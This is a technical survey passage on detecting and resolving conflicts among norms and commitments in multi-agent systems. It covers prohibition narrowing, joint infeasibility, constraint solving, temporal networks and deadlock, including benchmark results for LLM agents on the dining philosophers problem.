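The main objection to automatic narrowing is that it produces a norm nobody wrote. The procedure narrows the ban on Rod delivering to Jules without regard to the reason for it. If the marketplace imposed the ban because Jules had used stolen cards, the exception would defeat the ban's purpose, and Jules would have created that exception himself by paying. Similarly, narrowing the helicopter ban allows the commander to fly to the workers' location even though the weather there is still bad.

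In other cases, narrowing a prohibition gives its author exactly what they would want. *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent that owes another agent 2 euros for one item and 20 euros for another. To stop it from taking on more debts before it settles these, the marketplace prohibits it from paying the other agent for anything. Without exceptions, the agent could never settle the old debts. The procedure adds an exception for each of the two payments, so the agent can pay what it owes and nothing else.

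A program that sees only the norms cannot tell these cases apart. Gaertner and colleagues accept that some systems should narrow the obligation instead, for example if agents must not act while a conflict exists. The designer then has to decide which norm gives way, and most of the approaches that Santos and colleagues reviewed do this by setting priorities. Three principles come from law:

- **The later norm prevails.** A new instruction replaces an old one.
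- **The more specific norm prevails.** In an example from the survey, one rule forbids eating with one's fingers and a narrower rule allows it for asparagus.
- **The higher-ranking norm prevails.** A commander's order takes precedence over a sergeant's.

Vasconcelos and colleagues let designers write such priorities as policies, each specifying which of two norms the program should narrow. If no policy covers the pair, the program narrows the new norm.

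Priorities answer part of the objection, because they follow an order that people chose in advance instead of always favouring obligations. But the principles can conflict, for example when one favours the more specific instruction and another favours the later one. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, discuss a patient, Karli, who gives instructions to an AI agent over several years. Suppose she first tells it that it must share her health conditions with her children, and later tells it not to share her medical records. The first instruction is more specific, but under their proposed rules the later ban prevails, and the agent stops sharing anything with the children. If Karli had given the instructions in the opposite order, the agent could share her health conditions with the children but no other records.

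Their rules also favour the prohibition when two instructions only partly overlap, whichever came first. For example, if Karli lets the agent tell her family about her prescriptions but forbids it to share medical information with staff at her clinic, it must not tell a cousin who works there. This is the opposite of the marketplace's default, where obligations prevail. Favouring the prohibition makes sense for private information, because the agent can share a withheld record later but cannot take back one it has shared.

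Olson and colleagues call the agent's conclusion an estimate of what Karli believes, because she may have an exception in mind that she hasn't mentioned. The safest solution is to ask her. Agents in some of the surveyed work similarly renegotiate a contract when they find a conflict in it. For the rescue operation, Vasconcelos and colleagues present the possible exceptions as options for the people in charge. The commander can fly despite the weather, or share intelligence with a partner team whose helicopters can still fly. The second option also needs an exception, because another norm forbids sharing intelligence.

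Rule authors can also indicate in advance which rules allow exceptions. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) uses a policy language with two kinds of rules, strict and defeasible. A strict rule always overrides a conflicting defeasible rule, so an author who wants no exceptions to a ban on flying in bad weather can make it strict. This does not help if two strict rules conflict. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) resolves conflicts before the agent starts work by choosing which norms to keep, change or remove, which saves the agent effort later. Deciding early also lets the rule authors review the changes, but it cannot cover norms that arise from the agents' own actions, such as Rod's obligation to deliver.

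Priorities between norms, like overrides between commitments, are least useful when the two sides accept no common authority. Santos and colleagues report that in the OWL-POLAR framework, a later norm prevails over an earlier one only if the same authority issued both, and a more specific norm prevails over a more general one only if both belong to the same organisation.

### Norms for LLM agents

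*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to LLM agents. Its prototype, AgenticRei, checks every tool call and every message to another agent before it takes effect. The program reduces each one to an agent, an action and a resource, looks for norms that apply, and then allows or blocks the action. It blocks anything that no norm permits. The language model has no part in the decision, so a persuasive prompt cannot override a rule.

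A company might prohibit agents from exporting regulated datasets but permit agents with a credential from its compliance authority to export them. The two norms conflict when an agent has the credential, because both apply to it. A written priority puts the permission first, so the agent may export the data. The priority is part of the policy, so people can inspect it and a higher authority can regulate it.

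AgenticRei also finds some indirect clashes by using a hierarchy of categories. If a designer has recorded that a children's cancer record is a health record and that health records are protected information, a ban on reading protected information also covers the cancer record. The designer does not have to change the ban when the company adds a new type of record, but somebody still has to put it in the right category.

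The checks are fast enough to run before every action. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent on communication between programs. The prototype only simulates credential verification, and Joshi and colleagues have not yet connected it to production agent systems.

Checking actions one at a time can still reveal a conflict too late. In another of their examples, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the head of information security. If a separate norm prohibited the agent from messaging anyone outside its team, a check of the installation alone would allow it, and the agent would discover the conflict only when the system blocked its notification. To prevent this, the program would have to compare the new obligation with the prohibitions in force before allowing the installation. The marketplace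 procedure makes this kind of comparison whenever it adds a norm.

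## Commitments that agree in pairs but fail together

Charlie promised one car to three customers over two days. Charlie can keep any two of these promises but not all three. An agent will miss such conflicts if it compares promises only in pairs instead of considering them all together.

### Three promises, of which an agent can keep any two

De Clercq, Schockaert and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Commitment-Based Deals in Boolean Games*, study agents whose decisions consist of setting variables to true or false. Each agent controls its own variables and can make promises only about those. In one example, agent 1 controls three variables, b, c and d, and makes three commitments:

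- C(agent 1, agent 2, agent 2 does its part, b and d differ)
- C(agent 1, agent 3, agent 3 does its part, b and c differ)
- C(agent 1, agent 4, agent 4 does its part, c and d differ)

A hosting company could end up in this position. Suppose its agent stores three files, b, c and d, in two data centres, north and south. Each of three customers pays to have two of the files in different centres, so that one fire cannot destroy both. The agent can keep any two of these promises:

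| File b | File c | File d | Promises kept | Promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| south | north | north | b apart from d, b apart from c | c apart from d |
| north | south | north | b apart from c, c apart from d | b apart from d |
| north | north | south | b apart from d, c apart from d | b apart from c |

It cannot keep all three promises. If c and d are both in a different centre from b, they must be in the same centre, because there are only two. That breaks the promise to keep c and d apart. A test that compares promises in pairs would find no conflict, even with perfect knowledge of the domain.

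### A test for every group of promises

De Clercq and colleagues call an agent's commitments consistent if every group of them passes a test: if all the antecedents in the group can hold together, all the consequents must be able to hold together too. A group can be any size, from one commitment to the full set. In symbols, let ante(G) stand for all the antecedents in a group G, con(G) for all its consequents, and δ for fixed limits on what the agents can do. The test is then:

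if ante(G) ∧ δ is satisfiable, then con(G) ∧ δ must be satisfiable.

The sign ∧ means "and", and a statement is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true.

Their main example has four nations that each decide whether to disarm. Nation 1 regards nation 2 as a threat and nation 3 as an ally. It feels safe if nation 2 disarms, or if it and nation 3 both stay armed. It makes two commitments:

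- C(nation 1, nation 2, nation 2 disarms, nation 1 disarms)
- C(nation 1, nation 3, nation 3 stays armed, nation 1 stays armed)

Nation 1 would feel safe after keeping either promise, so it has a reason to make both. But nations 2 and 3 decide independently, so nation 2 may disarm while nation 3 stays armed. Nation 1 would then have to both disarm and stay armed, so the two commitments are inconsistent. It can fix this by promising to stay armed only if nations 2 and 3 both do. The two antecedents then cannot both be true, as in the conference reviewer's repaired commitments.

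Testing only the full set of promises can miss a conflict. Suppose nation 1 keeps its original two promises and adds a third, to stay armed if nation 2 stays armed. The three promises' conditions can never all hold, because nation 2 cannot both disarm and stay armed. The full set therefore passes the test automatically, even though the original two promises still conflict. Testing every group catches the conflict, but the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of promises.

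If an agent's commitments are consistent, it has a way to fulfil all the ones that become active, whatever the other agents do, because those commitments form a group that has passed the test. The agent can also run the test on its own commitments without seeing anyone else's. In the disarmament example, nation 1 can check its commitments without knowing that nation 4 has promised to disarm if the other three nations do.

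The definition also avoids some false alarms. The auctioneer's ten offers of one painting are consistent, because only one bid can be the highest.

### When there is not enough time or money

Agents also break promises because they run out of a resource, such as time. In an example from Günay and Yolum, a conference assigns five papers to a reviewer who has time for only three. No two of the assignments contradict each other. If the papers take equally long, the reviewer can handle any three of them, so even checking every group of three would reveal no conflict.

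Günay and Yolum call a set of commitments feasible if it is possible for the agents to fulfill all of them. Agents may still break commitments in a feasible set, but if the set is infeasible, at least one commitment will fail unless somebody changes the commitments or finds more resources.

De Clercq and colleagues point out two differences between feasibility and their own notion of consistency. One is that feasibility can take into account help from other agents. Suppose an agent has promised two payments but has money for only one. Its commitments are inconsistent, but they may be feasible if a reliable customer has promised to pay it in time. Most businesses pay their suppliers partly out of expected income, so feasibility seems closer to how they work. The drawback is that the agent may break one of its own promises if the customer doesn't pay.

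The other difference concerns promises that cannot become active together. Suppose nation 1 promises nation 2 to disarm if nation 2 disarms, and to stay armed if nation 2 stays armed. Nation 1 can always keep its word, but the pair is infeasible because nation 2 cannot do both, so no future fulfils both commitments. The auctioneer's ten offers would be infeasible for the same reason. Feasibility is a good test for active commitments, but for offers it can raise false alarms that a consistency test avoids.

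### Solving a small case by hand

Günay and Yolum check feasibility by treating it as a constraint satisfaction problem, which has variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints that rule out some combinations of values. A solver program looks for one value per variable that satisfies every constraint. When the promises concern tasks, each variable can be the day the agent starts a task. The promised dates determine the domain, and the agent's resources determine the constraints.

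Suppose a workshop's agent has promised three repairs between Monday and Thursday. The workshop has one bench, so it can work on only one repair at a time.

| Repair | Time needed | Promise | Possible starting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | two days in a row | ready by Thursday evening | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday |
| B | one day | done on Tuesday, while the customer is in town | Tuesday |
| C | one day | ready by Thursday evening, but a part arrives only on Wednesday morning | Wednesday, Thursday |

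The workshop can do any two of these repairs. It can do B on Tuesday, then A on Wednesday and Thursday. It can do A on Monday and Tuesday, then C on Wednesday. It can also do B and C, since they never need the same day.

To check all three, a solver can start with B, which has to take place on Tuesday. Repair A then cannot start on Monday or Tuesday, because either way it would need the bench on Tuesday. It has to start on Wednesday, which fills the bench on Wednesday and Thursday. That leaves no day for C, so the three promises cannot all be kept.

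The repairs need four days of work and the bench is free for four days, so comparing these totals would not reveal the problem. The bench is idle on Monday because no repair can usefully start then. If the workshop could interrupt repair A, it could work on A on Monday and Wednesday, B on Tuesday and C on Thursday. The solver would then find this schedule, and the agent could use it as its plan.

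*Generating, ranking, and enacting commitment protocols* (2013), a doctoral thesis from Boğaziçi University, proposes that agents make this check before they promise anything. They would generate their own commitment protocols and negotiate only over feasible ones.

### Choosing which promise to give up

An agent that learns its promises are infeasible also needs to know what it could change. Chalmers, Preece and colleagues, in *Commitment Management Through Constraint Reification* (2004), describe a solver that provides this information. In their example, two agents pool a resource, with 12 units from one and 10 from the other, so they can supply 22 units at any time. They have three commitments:

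- c1: 5 units from time 0 to 5
- c2: 3 units from time 6 to 10
- c3: 5 units from time 0 to 7

A customer then asks for 15 units from time 0 to 10. Adding up the amounts shows that the agents cannot accept this request and keep all three promises:

| Time | Existing commitments | New request | Total needed | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 10 (c1 and c3) | 15 | 25 | 22 |
| 5 to 6 | 5 (c3) | 15 | 20 | 22 |
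| 6 to 7 | 8 (c2 and c3) | 15 | 23 | 22 |
| 7 to 10 | 3 (c2) | 15 | 18 | 22 |

The request is compatible with any one existing commitment, since the two together never need more than 20 units. But the agents cannot supply it along with both c1 and c3, or both c2 and c3. They can accept it by breaking c3 alone, or by breaking both c1 and c2.

The solver finds these options by giving each commitment a value, which is 1 if the agents keep it and 0 if they break it. This technique is called constraint reification. If the agents must keep a commitment, they can fix its value at 1, and the solver then searches only for solutions that keep it.

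Chalmers and colleagues compare the options by revenue, with a penalty of 5 for each broken commitment. Refusing the request earns 24, breaking c3 earns 27, and breaking c1 and c2 earns 12. The agents would therefore accept the request and break c3. If the penalty for breaking c3 were more than 8, refusing would earn more. The calculation leaves out the loss to c3's creditor, unless the penalty reflects it.

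### When the problem is only timing

Deadlines alone can make some promises impossible to keep. In *Temporal constraint networks*, Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991) describe an efficient test for cases where each rule limits the time between two events. Each rule has the form Y − X ≤ w, meaning Y happens at most w days after X. If w is negative, Y must happen before X, so Y − X ≤ −3 means Y happens at least three days before X.

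A simple temporal network represents each event as a point and each rule of the form "Y happens at most w units of time after X" as an arrow from X to Y labeled with the number w. Some schedule satisfies all the rules if and only if the network has no negative cycle, which is a closed loop of arrows whose numbers add up to less than zero.

This test can find the problem when the merchant promised delivery within a day but relied on a courier that needs at least three days. The three events are the payment, the handover to the courier and the delivery.

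| Rule | Inequality | Arrow | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goods arrive at most one day after payment | delivery − payment ≤ 1 | payment → delivery | 1 |
| The courier needs at least three days | handover − delivery ≤ −3 | delivery → handover | −3 |
| The merchant hands over the goods only after payment | payment − handover ≤ 0 | handover → payment | 0 |

The arrows form a loop whose numbers add up to −2, so the three inequalities cannot all hold. Adding them cancels the left sides, because every event appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and leaves 0 ≤ −2.

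Any two of the three rules are compatible, but all three cannot be met together. The merchant could meet its deadline with this courier by handing over the goods two days before payment. If it waited for payment, it could meet the deadline with a faster courier, or keep this courier and deliver later.

If the merchant instead promises delivery within four days, the loop adds up to 1 and a schedule exists. A program can find one by computing the shortest path from the payment to every other event, where a path's length is the sum of the numbers on its arrows. These lengths give the latest possible times, day 4 for the delivery and day 1 for the handover. These times satisfy every rule because the shortest path to Y is never longer than the shortest path to X plus the number on the arrow from X to Y. The shortest paths back to the payment give the earliest times, day 0 for the handover and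 day 3 for the delivery.

Simple temporal networks cannot represent a choice between two orders. The workshop with one bench can do repair A before or after repair B, but not at the same time. Dechter and colleagues handle such choices by splitting the problem into several simple networks, one for each combination of choices. Three repairs form three pairs, each with two possible orders, so there are eight networks to check. The networks also cannot represent amounts of a resource, such as the pool of 22 units.

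### Checking several norms at once

Norms can fail together in the same way as promises. The 2017 survey by Santos and colleagues found no method for detecting conflicts among three or more norms, but Silvestre and da Silva (2016), in *Verifying Conflicts among Multiple Norms in Multi-agent Systems*, had described one a year earlier. Their example has three norms for one agent:

- The agent must wear a red shirt.
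- The agent must not wear red trousers.
- The agent must wear a shirt and trousers of the same colour.

The agent can satisfy any two of the three norms, but no outfit satisfies all three. A red shirt with blue trousers satisfies the norms on shirts and trousers, an all-red outfit satisfies the norms on shirts and matching colours, and an all-blue outfit satisfies the norms on trousers and matching colours.

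The program first rewrites each norm as a permission. An obligation to wear a red shirt becomes permission to wear one, and the ban on red trousers becomes permission to wear trousers of any other colour. A group of norms is free of conflict if its permissions all allow at least one situation in common.

To limit the search, the program then sorts the norms into sets whose members all apply in the same context, to the same agent or role, and to the same action. It checks each set separately, first in pairs, then in larger groups, up to the full set.

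This helps more when the norms are spread evenly across the sets. Fourteen norms in one set form 16,369 groups of two or more, but the same norms in two sets of seven form only 240. Silvestre and da Silva's program took an extremely long time on 14 norms in a single set, but was far faster on 14 norms that had different contexts, agents and actions.

Silvestre, da Silva and colleagues (2019) report in *A Platform for Detection and Resolution of Conflicts among Multiple Norms* that a later version found 625 conflicts among 40 handwritten norms, without false alarms or omissions. Of these conflicts, 510 were among 13 norms, which form only 78 pairs, so at least 432 must involve three or more norms. But there may be far fewer separate problems, because any group that contains a conflicting pair or triple also conflicts. A designer would probably find it more useful to see only the smallest conflicting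 groups.

The sorting also limits the program to direct conflicts. It would never compare an obligation to evacuate workers with a ban on flying helicopters, because they concern different actions and would go into different sets. Shortages would raise the same problem, since a professor's time may run out because of lectures, reviews and conference trips, which are all different actions. A program that looks for shortages should instead group promises by the resource they share, such as one person's time or one company's stock.

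### What the check needs to know

Checking feasibility requires knowing how much of each resource the agent has, how much each task needs and when, and whether the resource can be reused afterwards, like a car, or is used up, like an hour of work. The promises alone don't contain all of this information. Günay and Yolum assume that a description of the domain lists the resources each task requires.

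Agents usually keep their capacities private, so an outside service cannot run the check unless they share this information. This privacy also complicates delegation. A professor who has to give a lecture and attend a conference at the same time could delegate the lecture to a teaching assistant. But the professor's agent may not know whether the assistant is free, and if the assistant is busy too, delegating only transfers the conflict to the assistant. Günay and Yolum therefore recommend that the two agents communicate before the transfer.

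Designers often cannot predict the amounts a role will require. A reviewer's role might specify three papers, but the conference may assign more if it receives more submissions than expected. Designers also don't know the dates of a professor's lectures and conferences when they define that role. These duties clash only on some dates, so removing one from the role would make little sense, and the check for conflicts has to wait until the dates are known.

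Sometimes an agent learns how much time a task needs only by doing it. Suppose a reviewer has 12 hours, and each paper takes between three and six. Two papers will certainly fit, three or four may fit, and five will not, because they need at least 15 hours. If the reviewer's agent plans for the longest time, it accepts only two papers and may waste half the hours. If it plans for the shortest, it accepts four and will probably have to break a promise.

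The agent can reduce this risk by repeating the check as the work proceeds. Suppose it accepts three papers and expects each to take four hours, but the first takes six. The other two would need eight hours, and only six are left. If the agent checks again now, it can warn the chair before starting either paper. Otherwise, it will discover the shortage near the deadline, when the chair may be unable to find another reviewer.

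If nobody can take over the extra work, Günay and Yolum suggest compensating the creditor or choosing which promise to break. The professor could compensate by giving the missed lecture on another day, but this new commitment also has to fit into the schedule. An agent choosing which promise to break may do best to give up the one that needs the most resources, because this can free enough time to keep several smaller ones.

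## Commitments that leave every agent waiting

Agents can make compatible promises, have everything they need to keep them, and still get nothing done. Suppose a seller and a buyer make these two commitments:

- C(seller, buyer, the buyer pays, the seller ships the goods)
- C(buyer, seller, the goods arrive, the buyer pays)

The seller has the goods and the buyer has the money, so they could fulfil both commitments. But if each agent acts only once its own promise binds it, the seller waits for the payment while the buyer waits for the goods, and they are in a deadlock.

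Looking for violations will not reveal this deadlock, because neither commitment becomes active and so neither agent breaks a promise by doing nothing. To an observer, the exchange looks like an offer that nobody accepted.

The seller may still decide to trust the buyer and ship first, so a program given only the two commitments can warn of a possible deadlock but can't report a certain one. If it is also told that neither agent will go first, it can use the test for simple temporal networks. If delivery takes at least one day, the rules are payment − shipping ≤ 0, shipping − arrival ≤ −1 and arrival − payment ≤ 0. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, so no schedule satisfies all three.

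*Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007) treats the question of who should act first as a problem of risk. An agent that commits too readily may get nothing in return, but if agents are too cautious, the protocol can deadlock. Yolum and Singh propose that agents make concessions step by step. For example, a buyer could pay in advance for a small part of an order, and the seller could then ship that part.

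The NetBill protocol avoids the problem differently. Its buyer can go first without handing over any money, because accepting the quote is only a promise to pay.

### Four conditions for a deadlock

Programs that share one computer can also deadlock. The classic paper on the problem, by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), gives four conditions for deadlock that textbooks still use. University of Illinois Chicago's *Deadlocks* explains that all four are necessary, so removing any one of them prevents deadlock.

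Suppose two delivery agents, A and B, each need a van and a loading dock. A has the van and waits for the dock, while B has the dock and waits for the van.

| Condition | In the example | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | only one agent can use the van or the dock at a time | build a dock that both can use at once |
| Hold and wait | each agent keeps what it has while it waits for the rest | make agents reserve both together or neither |
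| No preemption | nobody can take the van or the dock away from an agent | let a dispatcher reassign them |
| Circular wait | A waits for B, and B waits for A | make every agent reserve the dock before the van |

A feasibility check would find no problem with the two deliveries, because A could deliver first and B could follow. The agents created the deadlock afterwards by the order in which they took the van and the dock. Deadlock differs from joint infeasibility mainly in that a plan that keeps every promise may exist, but the agents are no longer following one.

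LLM agents may deadlock more often than ordinary programs because they are slow. A database program typically holds a lock for milliseconds, but *CoAgent* (2026) points out that an LLM agent may hold one for minutes while it reasons, which makes deadlocks routine.

### Drawing who waits for whom

A wait-for graph has one point for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. In the delivery example, one arrow runs from A to B and another from B to A. The arrows form a cycle, which is a path that leads back to its starting point.

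A program can draw the same graph from conditional commitments if it knows who can make each antecedent true. Suppose three agents are preparing a report for publication:

- C(writer, lawyer, the analyst delivers the figures, the writer sends a draft)
- C(analyst, writer, the lawyer clears the data, the analyst delivers the figures)
- C(lawyer, analyst, the writer sends a draft, the lawyer clears the data)

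The writer waits for the analyst, the analyst waits for the lawyer, and the lawyer waits for the writer. Each agent is a party to only two of the three commitments, so none can see the whole cycle without learning about the third.

If an agent needs everything it waits for, a cycle always means deadlock, because no agent in the cycle can proceed until the next one has. The reverse also holds when there is only one of each resource, such as a single van. According to Temple University's *Deadlocks*, such a system has a deadlock if and only if its wait-for graph has a cycle.

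A cycle does not always mean deadlock if an agent can choose between several sources. Suppose the writer can use figures from either the analyst or a librarian, and the librarian is free to answer. The graph gains an arrow from the writer to the librarian, and the cycle remains. But the librarian sends the figures, the writer sends the draft, the lawyer clears the data, and the analyst is no longer stuck.

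When a waiting agent needs only one of several others to act, the program should instead check whether that agent's arrows lead, directly or through others, to an agent that isn't waiting. If they do, and the agent that isn't waiting does its part, the agents along the path can proceed one after another. If the arrows lead only to waiting agents, the group is deadlocked. In the example, this would happen if the librarian were waiting for the lawyer.

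The same distinction applies to interchangeable resources. If a company has two vans and different agents hold them, an agent that needs a van waits for whichever comes back first. A program that reports every cycle would raise false alarms in such cases.

### LLM agents at the philosophers' table

The standard test problem for deadlock is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses it to test LLM agents.

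Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step, it can grab its left or right fork, release its forks or wait. After a meal, it puts both forks back and is hungry again. It can see only whether its own two forks are free. If all five philosophers grab their left forks, each waits for the neighbour on its right, and the wait-for graph is a cycle around the whole table.

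Five LLM agents, all running the same model, played the philosophers. Hasan and BusiReddyGari warned the agents about deadlock and asked them to avoid it, maximize the group's meals and share the meals fairly. In simultaneous mode, all agents chose their actions at once. In sequential mode, they took turns, and each saw the result of the previous choices. The researchers also ran a baseline that chose actions at random.

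| Model | Episodes per mode | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential | Meals per step, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 0% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 0% | 0.146 |
| Random choices | 30 | 13.3% | 0% | 0.303 |

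The simultaneous rates range from 25% to 90%, and random choices led to fewer deadlocks than any of the models. The estimates are rough because there were so few episodes. GPT-5.2's true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, which overlaps with the range for random choices. Three of the models served more meals than the random baseline, so a low deadlock rate alone does not show good coordination.

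The agents failed mainly because they reasoned alike. In one episode with three philosophers, all running on GPT-5.2, each agent decided to follow a "consistent order" and picked up its right fork first. This is close to a correct solution, in which the forks are numbered and every philosopher takes the lower-numbered one first. One philosopher then starts on the opposite side from the others, which breaks the cycle. But with "right fork first", every philosopher starts on the same side, which is how the deadlock arises. Random choices avoid it more often because five random agents rarely all do the same thing.

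The way Hasan and BusiReddyGari count deadlocks also affects the results. An episode ends as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork, so the agents cannot notice the problem and release a fork. An episode also counts as a deadlock if the agents reach the 30-step limit without making progress. Such timeouts explain Claude's high deadlock rate in sequential mode. About 36% of its agents' actions were waiting, compared with about 11% for Gemini, and most of the rest were attempts to grab unavailable forks. No cycle formed in these episodes, so a program searching a wait-for graph for cycles would have missed them.

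### What reduced the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks. All these results are for simultaneous mode, and meal counts cover the whole table.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of discussion before acting | 20 | 0% | 0.557 |
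| Five rounds of discussion before acting | 20 | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% | 0.146 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5.0% | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0% | 0.275 |
| A rule on which fork to take first | 20 | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10.0% | 1.111 |

A single round of messages barely helped because each agent sent its message along with its action. By the time a neighbour read "I will take my left fork", the sender had already taken it. Some models deadlocked more often with messages. Llama 4 Maverick's deadlock rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3%, and GPT-5.2's from 25% to 65%. In the first version of the benchmark, agents did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time.

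Three rounds of discussion let the agents settle who would go first before any of them touched a fork. This required four to five times as many calls to the model. No deadlocks occurred in 20 episodes, but that is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%, so it is too early to conclude that three rounds work better than five.

The rule on forks worked without extra overhead. Even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first, and odd-numbered ones took the left. Some neighbours therefore reached for the same fork first, and the one who missed it waited without holding a fork, so a cycle of waiting could not form. Each of the 20 episodes produced 22 meals in 30 steps, which suggests that the agents followed the rule closely. However, they shared these meals less evenly than after three rounds of discussion. The rule also requires somebody to number the agents, which may be difficult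 when they have different owners.

The models' abilities probably had little to do with the improvement at larger tables, because the deadlock rate for random choices also fell, from 13.3% to 0%, with ten philosophers. The only possible cycle at such a table includes everyone, and ten agents are less likely than five to all hold one fork at the same time. A marketplace lacks this protection because a cycle can form between any two agents that make conditional promises to each other, so adding agents could create more deadlocks.

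### Newer models

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested newer models in June, with five philosophers and 30 episodes per model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%.

These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the agents took turns in a random order, had different instructions and played only five rounds, so they don't establish that GPT-5.4 coordinates worse than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4's result does show that taking turns is not enough to prevent deadlock, even for a newer model whose instructions describe the exact state to avoid.

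A low deadlock rate can be misleading, because agents that do nothing can avoid every deadlock. In the new results, a smaller model, Mistral-Small 24B, deadlocked in only 16.7% of episodes, but its philosophers never ate. The four leading models averaged between about 1.4 and 2.6 meals per episode for the whole table. A test of agents that make promises should likewise count how many promises they keep.

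Despite these failures, models can recognise a deadlock in some settings. According to *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), Jain and Purandare found that leading models reliably detect deadlocks in small programs when they can see all the code. An agent at the table has a harder task because it must predict what the others are about to do. An agent in a marketplace may not know what the others have promised.

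### Ruling out deadlock in advance

Programmers usually prevent deadlocks by designing fixed rules into the system. A system can instead check every request while it runs and grant it only if all the programs could still finish, but this requires knowing in advance how much each program might need. Course notes from the University of Virginia describe fixed rules as far more common in practice. Where such rules are not enough, operating systems more often detect a deadlock, stop a program and restart it than check every request.

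The best-known rule is to number all the resources and require every agent to take them in increasing order. An agent then waits only for a resource with a higher number than any it already holds, so the agents can't end up waiting for each other in a cycle. In such a cycle, each agent would be waiting for a resource held by the next agent, which would be waiting for a resource with a still higher number. The numbers would have to keep rising around the cycle and still return to the first number, which is impossible.

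A marketplace could apply the same idea to promises by numbering the steps of a sale and letting a promise depend only on an earlier step. If payment is step 1 and shipping is step 2, the seller may promise to ship once the buyer pays, but the buyer may not make payment depend on shipment. This prevents the deadlock but puts the risk on the buyer, who must pay before seeing the goods. Both sides would have to accept this order of steps, or the marketplace would have to protect the buyer, for example by holding the money until the goods arrive.

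Another approach is to let a new request interrupt a waiting agent. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent goes to sleep when it sends a request, and the agent that receives the request wakes up. If the receiver was waiting for another agent, the system deletes that wait. Each new arrow therefore leads to an agent with no outgoing arrows, so the new arrow cannot complete a cycle. This keeps the agents running, but an agent that wakes up may still lack what it was waiting for. For example, the seller and the buyer would both be awake, but the system would not require either of them to go first.

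### Workflows with a proof

Messages can cause deadlocks even when agents agree on the order of steps in a sale. *Tosca* explains that agents with no shared memory may observe messages in incompatible orders and end up waiting for each other. A designer who writes a separate program for each agent has to make sure that whenever one agent waits for a message, another agent will send it.

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, avoid this by having the designer write a single workflow for the whole group. The workflow language is a written form of message sequence charts, which are diagrams with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. It adds steps for model calls, tool calls and human decisions. A program called ZipperGen turns the workflow into a separate program for each agent.

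Each message in the workflow becomes a "send" in one agent's program and a "receive" in another's. For the sale, the designer has to write either the payment or the goods first. If the payment comes first, the buyer's program sends it and then waits for the goods, while the seller's program waits for the payment and then sends the goods. No workflow can produce two programs that each start by waiting for the other.

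Choices need more care because other agents may depend on the outcome. In one example, a planner decides whether a human should review its plan. An executor carries out the plan, and an orchestrator combines the result with the review, if there is one. The orchestrator has to be told whether to expect a review. The reviewer and the executor also work in parallel, so the result may arrive before the review. ZipperGen solves both problems by giving every choice an owner and adding messages that tell the other agents involved what the owner decided. If the planner asks for a review, the orchestrator's program takes the review first, even if the result arrives earlier.

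Bollig and colleagues proved that the resulting programs cannot deadlock, and they checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. Any partial run of the programs can continue to completion, whatever the models output, as long as the workflow's messages and data types match. The proof also covers workflows that an LLM writes while the system is running, because ZipperGen checks them before it generates the programs.

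The proof does not cover several other ways in which the agents can get stuck or fail:

- A model call may never return.
- A loop may never end, because the proof considers only runs that finish.
- The computer may never give some agent its turn to run.
- The agents may finish with a wrong answer.

The proof also treats each model or tool call as a single step, so it doesn't cover deadlocks that arise inside the calls. Agents can still deadlock if two tool calls each wait for a file that the other has locked. All the agents also have to run the programs that ZipperGen generates, which is realistic within one company but less so in an open marketplace.

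A workflow that runs can still give the wrong result. In a small experiment, Bollig and colleagues asked six models to write workflows that split a calculation among three agents, with ten runs per model. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on its first attempt every time, but four of the ten gave the wrong result because it had misapplied an instruction about division by zero. Three smaller models never wrote a valid workflow in up to eight attempts per run, so ZipperGen rejected all their attempts before any agent started.

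### Checking for cycles in every frame

If agents' plans change too quickly for a fixed workflow, a program can look for cycles while they act. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this in two video games. Two agents prepare soup in the cooking game Overcooked, and up to five hunt down an enemy in the battle game Honor of Kings. One LLM plans for all of them and gives each agent a list of actions. The list can include explicit waits, such as waiting until a teammate has finished its third step.

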